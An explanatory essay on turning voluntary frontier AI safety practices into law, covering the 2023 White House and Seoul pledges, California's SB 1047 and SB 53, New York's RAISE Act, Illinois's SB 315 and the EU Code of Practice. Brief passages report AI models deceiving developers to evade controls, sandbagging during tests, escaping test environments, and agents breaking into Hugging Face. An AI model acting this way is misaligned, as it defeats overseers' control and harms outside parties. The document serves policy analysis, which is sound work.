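# Using the law to extend AI safety practices to every frontier developer

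## Why voluntary safety practices might need the force of law, and the 2023 proposal to require them

Frontier AI regulation is law, existing or proposed, that governs how companies develop and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. Much of what they do to prevent disasters began voluntarily. Some test their strongest models for dangerous abilities, publish their safety rules and disclose when something goes wrong, while others do less. One proposal for closing that gap is codification, which means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty.

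A developer can test its models for dangerous capabilities, for instance by checking whether a model would help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It can write a safety framework, a policy that sets out how it tests for severe risks, which results trigger safeguards, and who in the company decides. It can secure the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. It can also report incidents to a government or the public, so that other developers can avoid repeating the same failures.

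### The voluntary pledges and their record

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, lists the commitments, which include security testing before release, partly by independent experts, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a comment published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead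 to binding rules.

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored the sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

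The last figure needs careful interpretation because the scores measure disclosure, which most of the eight commitments never promised. A company that guards its model weights well has reasons not to publish how, and some signatories barely develop models at all. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing kept its commitments, which is a defect in the pledge whether or not the company did.

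At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed another set of pledges. The signatories included most of the big American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The list later grew to twenty. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep a risk below the threshold.

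When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Compliance later improved somewhat, and as of December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Six signatories had none, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. None of the three Chinese signatories had produced one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records. Compliance had been worse with a more specific promise made at the Bletchley summit of 2023, where four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's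 *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Publishing a framework is also easier than making it thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and a company's practices can be better or worse than its framework. But a company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from what companies chose to write down.

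Companies also weakened some of their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed its framework from saying what the company "would" do to what it "may" do. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough, though it explained its reasons at length.

The US government still prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, which covers internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any means of enforcement. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, did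 not sign this one. The six companies have since each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls a month later, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The dates make it easier to tell when a company has broken its commitments than the 2023 wording did, but so far there is no penalty for missing one.

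### The competition argument

Bad faith could explain this record, but so could competition, which may lead even a company that wants to be careful to cut corners.

Suppose only two firms sell frontier models, and each chooses to be careful or careless. A careful firm tests fully and delays a release when a test goes badly. The numbers, which are invented, show what one firm earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
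|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 10 | 5 |
| Firm is careless | 12 | 6 |

If the rival is careful, the firm earns 10 by being careful too and 12 by being careless, because it gets to market first and takes customers. If the rival is careless, the firm earns 5 by being careful and 6 by being careless too. The firm therefore earns more by being careless whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both end up careless and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a pledge to be careful doesn't change the payoffs that create it.

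A law can change the numbers. Say that a careless firm expects to lose an amount *p* in penalties. Against a careful rival it now earns 12 − *p*, which is less than 10 once *p* is above 2. Against a careless rival it earns 6 − *p*, which is less than 5 once *p* is above 1. An expected penalty above 2 therefore makes care the better choice in both cases, and both firms get their 10. (Between 1 and 2 the law half works: a firm would stay careful against a careless rival but would still cheat on a careful one.)

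The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches one careless firm in ten, the fine must exceed 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 2. A fine that large is more than the 12 the careless firm earned, and the firm may not be able to pay it. If the regulator catches half of them, a fine just above 4 is enough. In this example, audits, reporting duties and whistleblower protection can deter carelessness as larger fines do, because they raise the chance of getting caught.

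If the rival operates where the law does not reach, it pays no penalty and stays careless. With an expected penalty of 3, the firm under the law earns 5 if it is careful and 3 if it is careless, so it stays careful. Its payoff is then 1 lower than the 6 it earned before the law, while its rival earns 12. The public still faces the risk from a careless developer, and the law-abiding firm now has a reason to move abroad or lobby for repeal.

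Some evidence suggests that companies do watch each other as the argument supposes. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Anthropic stated in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, though it would then also press the US government to act. If several companies adopt such clauses, a lapse at one allows the rest to lower their standards.

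However, one company scored 83% on the White House pledges, so the table must leave something out. Customers, staff and investors may punish carelessness, and firms that compete year after year can punish each other. The pay-offs probably also differ between firms. The argument for legal requirements is therefore strongest for the companies with the least reputation to lose, which are also the ones a voluntary pledge is least likely to reach.

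### The 2023 proposal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) sets out what a law might look like. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from universities and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. The involvement of company staff is relevant to a later dispute over whether large developers shape such rules to suit themselves.

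The paper defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The definition therefore excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, and leaves them to other laws. It says "could" because many of the proposed duties apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

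The 2023 proposal argues that three problems make frontier AI models hard to regulate by the usual method of policing risky uses in hospitals, courts or power stations. The first, the unexpected capabilities problem, is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds computing power and data, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly, and users find more of them after release by giving the model tools or better instructions. Some researchers reply that the sudden jumps are an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. The proposal counters that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, are often what matter, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would have predicted the jump.

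The deployment safety problem is that safeguards don't prevent every harmful use of a model. Users find wordings that get around its refusals, and the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees.

The proliferation problem is that a model is expensive to make but cheap to copy or run. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them publicly in violation of its terms. Someone could also steal a model before its developer releases it. A law that applied only from release would come too late in that case, so the 2023 proposal also includes duties during development.

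The 2023 proposal has three building blocks. The first is a standing process in which experts, companies, academics and civil society write safety standards and keep revising them. The second is visibility, meaning that developers register and report what they are doing, auditors check it, and the law protects whistleblowers. The third is a means of securing compliance. The options range from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can name offenders, fine them or shut them out of the market, to licences. A licence could cover release alone, as with medicines, or development too, as with the special certificates that US law requires for experimental aircraft. The proposal reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities and describes it as potentially excessive for the models of 2023.

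To cover firms outside the law's reach, they suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the jurisdiction can use, wherever its developer is based. Few companies would give up a large market to avoid a safety test. That seems right for products sold over the internet, but the approach does little about a model that a foreign developer uses only internally, or about weights that anyone can download.

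The standards themselves would require a developer to:

- assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends;
- let outside experts examine it, with enough access, time and money to do the job properly;
- follow a set protocol that ties release to the assessed risk, from no extra restrictions, through closer monitoring or limits on who may use the model and for what, to no release at all;
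- keep watching after release, for instance by repeating a lighter assessment every three months, and tighten the safeguards if the risk turns out higher.

The paper also counts a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could do without it. So a company may legitimately consider what is already available. But this comparison becomes a problem when the alternatives are models that other companies released carelessly.

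Anderljung and colleagues spend surprisingly little of their paper on why self-regulation would not be enough. Innovation can impose costs on people outside the company, which economists call externalities, and standards help only to the extent that developers comply with them. Competition gives developers a reason not to comply. The paper treats voluntary schemes as useful groundwork for law but judges them "unlikely to provide sufficient protection" alone. It came out in early July 2023, about two weeks before the White House pledges, so it had no record of kept or broken pledges to cite.

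### Whether a law can define "frontier"

A definition based on what a model could do is awkward for a court to use, because developers need to know before training starts whether the law covers them, and the dangerous capabilities may appear only afterwards. The authors concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute, and some of them preferred one covering any development that goes beyond existing capabilities.

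The 2023 paper's appendix considers several ways to define which models the law would cover. An expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but the list might gradually expand over the years. The law could cover any model likely to outperform those already shown to be safe, but a new algorithm or better data can make a model stronger in ways that are hard to see from its specifications. The simplest option is a compute threshold, which would apply the law to any foundation model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, such as the paper's example of 10^26. A developer can calculate that number from its plans, and at 2023 prices the computing alone would have cost around $100 million or more, so any developer above the threshold could afford a compliance department.

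A fixed compute threshold covers less over time because algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and could fall below the threshold with the same abilities. The 2023 proposal suggests a threshold that falls over time by formula. Because someone could also take a freely downloadable model from just below the threshold and train it further, the proposal suggests light duties for models within a factor of ten or a hundred of it. It treats none of these approaches as fully satisfactory. Lawmakers in California and the EU later used compute thresholds anyway, which suggests that they found a crude threshold they could apply more useful than an accurate one they could not. The improvement of algorithms therefore seems to be more a reason to update thresholds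 often than a reason to avoid them.

### Whether early rules would freeze immature practices

The other objection is that if nobody yet knows how to test a model well, a law requiring today's tests may keep companies running them long after better ones exist. The 2023 proposal acknowledges this risk, which it calls ossification, and adds that heavy rules could slow safety research. It recommends funding standards and evaluation methods first, holding back the strictest regulatory tools, and updating the requirements regularly. Regular updates would be hard for legislatures, which do not usually revise technical rules every year.

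Later evidence suggests that the objection holds for only some practices. Stelling and colleagues compared the typical framework with the best any company had achieved on each criterion. For risk governance (a responsible executive, a board committee, internal audit), the median score was 20% and the best available was 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have done these things for decades, and most AI companies had simply not adopted them. For risk analysis, the best available score was only 39%, perhaps because the methods do not exist yet. Protection against theft of model weights looked fairly mature, while measures against losing control of a model scored a median of 6% and consisted largely of research plans.

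A law could require audits, security and clear responsibility now without fixing many details in place, and leave the content of the tests to a body that can change it quickly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still only discussing an industry body to test models before release, so the tests remain unsettled three years after the 2023 proposal included them.

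Lawmakers can also avoid the timing problem by requiring each company to write and follow its own framework. The rules then improve as the companies learn. But a company that can be fined for breaking its promises, and not for promising little, has a strong incentive to weaken its commitments, for example by replacing "would" with "may".

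## US state laws: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

California made the first serious attempt in the United States to require these practices by law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent disasters and let courts judge whether they had. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then require less, mainly that each large developer publish its own safety framework and follow it.

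### SB 1047 and its veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds by regulation, which would have helped keep them from becoming outdated.

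These harms were mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records that would let others repeat them, and add safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

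Under SB 1047, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. A violation that caused harm, or an imminent threat to public safety, could have led to a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

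One clause bears directly on the problem of the less careful firms. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A developer with a weak protocol therefore risked losing in court because its rivals had better ones, and the standard would have risen as the careful firms improved. (It would also have sunk if they all got worse together.)

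In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared that this would give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, has the same 10^26 threshold and also ignores where models are used. He may have objected more to how much SB 1047 required of developers than to which developers it covered.

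The main objection from outside government came from people who release or depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company can't recall a model once others have copies, but SB 1047 would still have required it to take reasonable care that altered copies, including ones with the safeguards removed, did not cause critical harm. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the threat of liability would discourage companies from releasing weights, which would hurt academics, who cannot afford to train such models themselves.

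Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to copies in the developer's own control, and the final text limits it that way. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on heavy retraining would also have become responsible for the result, and no university was close to the $100 million threshold. These replies address the worries about shutdowns and direct burdens on academics, but only partly address the fear that companies would withhold weights, because reasonable care might have required withholding them for a sufficiently dangerous model. After the veto, Wiener said that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

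### What SB 53 requires

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), guided Wiener's next bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings close to the argument for codification. The legislature found that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

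SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, must:

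- publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- not silence or punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

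A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also:

- publish a safety framework and follow it, covering ten topics that include risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and the dangers of models used only inside the company;
- review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
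- summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, with the results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates on what the company has done.

Affiliates' revenue counts, so xAI is a large developer as part of SpaceX, regardless of its own revenue. A developer that reaches similar abilities with fewer than 10^26 operations has no obligations under the law. From 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but unlike the agency in SB 1047, it cannot make them.

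Under the incident rules, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not yet have to report the theft of its best model. SB 1047 would have counted the theft itself. Loss of control over a model likewise counts only once somebody has been hurt. Nobody has to be hurt, however, if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues note that models have since gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many such break-ins would not have to be reported.

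The whistleblower rules are stronger. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, the rules cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, while SB 1047 would also have protected other staff, contractors and unpaid advisers.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that skips its transparency report faces no such penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum per violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Unless there are many violations, the penalties will rarely exceed the profit from an early release, so the law must rely mostly on publicity.

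### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, because the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act closely follows SB 53 but omits its whistleblower rules. It also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53, at 72 hours, and a higher maximum penalty, at $3 million for repeat violations. The original act had allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay for its work. The office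 can write rules and demand further reports.

New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, although published accounts disagree on this. An early draft did require them, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the amending act, replaced that text with one that contains no audit duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a summary for lawyers, wrongly lists audits among the act's obligations and wrongly gives the start date as 1 July 2027. In May 2026 the sponsor of S. 8828 introduced *S. 10373* (2026), which would add a yearly outside check.

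Illinois did require audits, in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make developers hire independent auditors every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, registration starts on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts only on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* correctly gives 2028 as the start for audits, but it gives 2027 for most of the law and doesn't list the framework duty as a 2028 exception.

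| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
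| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

The Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents but may forbid note-taking and copying. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law, including whether it followed its own framework, but the auditor does not have to judge the framework's quality.

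### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

All three laws share this weakness. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, but sets no minimum for any of them. Suppose one company promises to delay releasing any model that gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, and another promises only to consider appropriate measures. If both then release such a model, only the first has broken the law. Each specific promise a careful firm makes therefore adds to its legal risk.

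Defenders of the approach can reply that publication lets outsiders compare the promises. The best example is the set of framework scores that Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025, which lets a buyer or a legislator see which companies promise less. Two researchers reviewed every score, and a commitment with "may" earned less than one with "will". OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and xAI 16%. G42 came third with 24%, though the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write its framework. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed.

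But comparing frameworks changes behaviour only if somebody acts on the results, and a company with little reputation to lose can ignore a low score. SB 1047 would have let a court act on the comparison. Under SB 53, a framework that covers all ten topics can be lawful even if it scores near the bottom.

The other reply is that breaking a promise now carries a penalty. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document of test results, although it had promised to share such results. The next month it published a final framework that dropped the specific danger thresholds in its draft, some of which Grok 4 had already exceeded, as Stelling and colleagues point out. If xAI released a model without a report today, it would violate SB 53 whatever its framework promised, because the statute itself requires one with each model. A company could still weaken a framework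 already in force, but it would have to publish its reasons.

This suggests that the laws have the most effect where they specify the duty themselves, as with transparency reports and incident deadlines, and the least effect on how safe a model must be. New York requires somewhat more than California, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The pending New York bill would go further by requiring the outside verifier to point out where a framework is too vague to check.

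### The first year of SB 53

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a legally binding "Frontier Compliance Framework" separate from its existing safety policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. A company with two documents can promise more in the voluntary one and be held in court mainly to the binding one, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

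In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. If a court accepted that kind of answer, a company could escape liability because it had written its own framework vaguely. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

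There is still little official evidence. Neither the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised summary of incidents nor the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports will appear before January 2027. Singer and colleagues treat it as an open question how detailed the frameworks should be.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 doesn't fit that allegation well, because it imposes no general duty to have adequate safeguards. It would support a claim only if OpenAI had broken its own framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report something the law required. The state remains free to sue under its other laws, where remedies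 can exceed $1 million.

### California's proposal to set the standards itself

On 18 November, two days after the suit, Newsom's administration recommended giving up the central feature of SB 53. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and have verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments.

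SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included both shutdown capability and compulsory outside checks, but not the power to order a shutdown or cap a line of research. California is already setting up part of a system for outside checks. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As his office describes them, neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

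State standards would remove the advantage of writing a weak framework, since a company could no longer choose its own minimum. The state would also have to know what to require, which is harder for tests of dangerous abilities than for security or audits. The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide.

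## The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

While California considers setting safety standards itself, the European Union has had binding safety duties since August 2025 and the power to enforce them since August 2026. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, states the duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details one way to meet them.

Article 53 of the Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU market that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25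 operations carries systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test.

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright match Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security matches Article 55. The independent experts who drafted it included Markus Anderljung, the first author of the 2023 proposal. A company that follows the Code can point to this as a sign of compliance, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that it is not "conclusive evidence". If a company signs the Code, the regulator concentrates on whether the company keeps to it, according to the European Commission.

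### From safety framework to incident report

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, sets out ten commitments. A signatory must first write a safety framework and finalize it at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework must specify the points at which the company will run quick tests and estimate when its models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far.

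The company then identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others by a structured process, and some of its testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody expected. None of the twelve public frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded promised a process of this kind, although several of those companies had already signed the Code. (A company can give the AI Office a fuller framework than the one it publishes.)

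For each risk, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, partly from tests of the model. Testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as a relevant attacker could, for instance by retraining it or giving it tools, and must guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. Qualified outsiders must test it too, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, the company normally has to give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

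Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the risk is too high, the company may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. The 2024 Seoul pledge contained a similar promise, but under the Code a regulator sees the company's reasoning.

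Safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them, including by retraining the model. Security must be able to stop insiders, as well as a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The listed measures include encrypting the weights and running models in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) so that a model cannot copy itself out. The security commitment ends once a developer publishes the weights. It never applies to a model weaker than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

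By the time a company releases a model, it should have given the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company normally updates it every six months for its most capable models. The company should also make clear who inside it is responsible for risk. The Code recommends a board committee to oversee risk and an executive to monitor it who does not also run research or products.

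If a model contributes to a serious incident, the first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

California's SB 53 has a much narrower rule on stolen weights than the Code does. But it makes large developers publish their frameworks, while the Code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. So the public may learn less under the Code than under SB 53, even though the EU regulator learns much more than California's does.

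### How the "state of the art" becomes a yardstick

Under SB 53, a company can lawfully write a weak framework and follow it. The Code makes this harder because it requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, and evaluations and risk estimates that are at least state of the art. The Code's glossary defines best practice as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

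The Code can turn one developer's safety practice into a requirement for every signatory without being amended. For example, a developer might discover that retraining a test copy of its model so that it stops refusing requests reveals dangerous abilities that ordinary testing misses. If it publishes the method and other researchers confirm that it works, a signatory that still tests only by asking the model questions falls short of the Code. That signatory must also update its framework and be ready to justify its choice of methods if the AI Office asks.

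This standard is more robust than SB 1047's comparison between rival companies because it includes research as well as company practice. Academics or a government institute can therefore raise it even when no company wants to.

The mechanism has limits, though. Many of the measures need only be "appropriate", which can mean no more than best practice. The drafters expected this standard to often require the state of the art, unless a simpler method could conclusively rule out the risk. The company still mainly decides how much risk to accept, but it must describe and justify its choice. And because the standard is based on the best existing work, it is low where that work is poor, as it still is for measures against losing control of a model.

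### Who signed, and whom the Act covers anyway

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and all major Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are absent. An April 2026 copy of the same page listed 28 signatories, but the eight that no longer appear were all small organisations.

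Most of the frontier companies that signed already had safety frameworks, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether the Code reaches less careful firms. xAI is a better test. Shah's July 2025 Reuters report, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company as supporting AI safety but calling other parts of the Act and Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach. A month later xAI published the framework that dropped its draft's specific danger thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to measurable tiers. The AI Office had said it would treat early signatories as acting in good faith while they caught up, so the lapse had no immediate consequence.

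Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures go far beyond the Act. The second objection has some basis, since the Act doesn't mention details such as five random samples per test. But Meta is still subject to Articles 53 and 55. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are enough, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's, so Meta is likely to be judged against the Code too. Companies that don't sign can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

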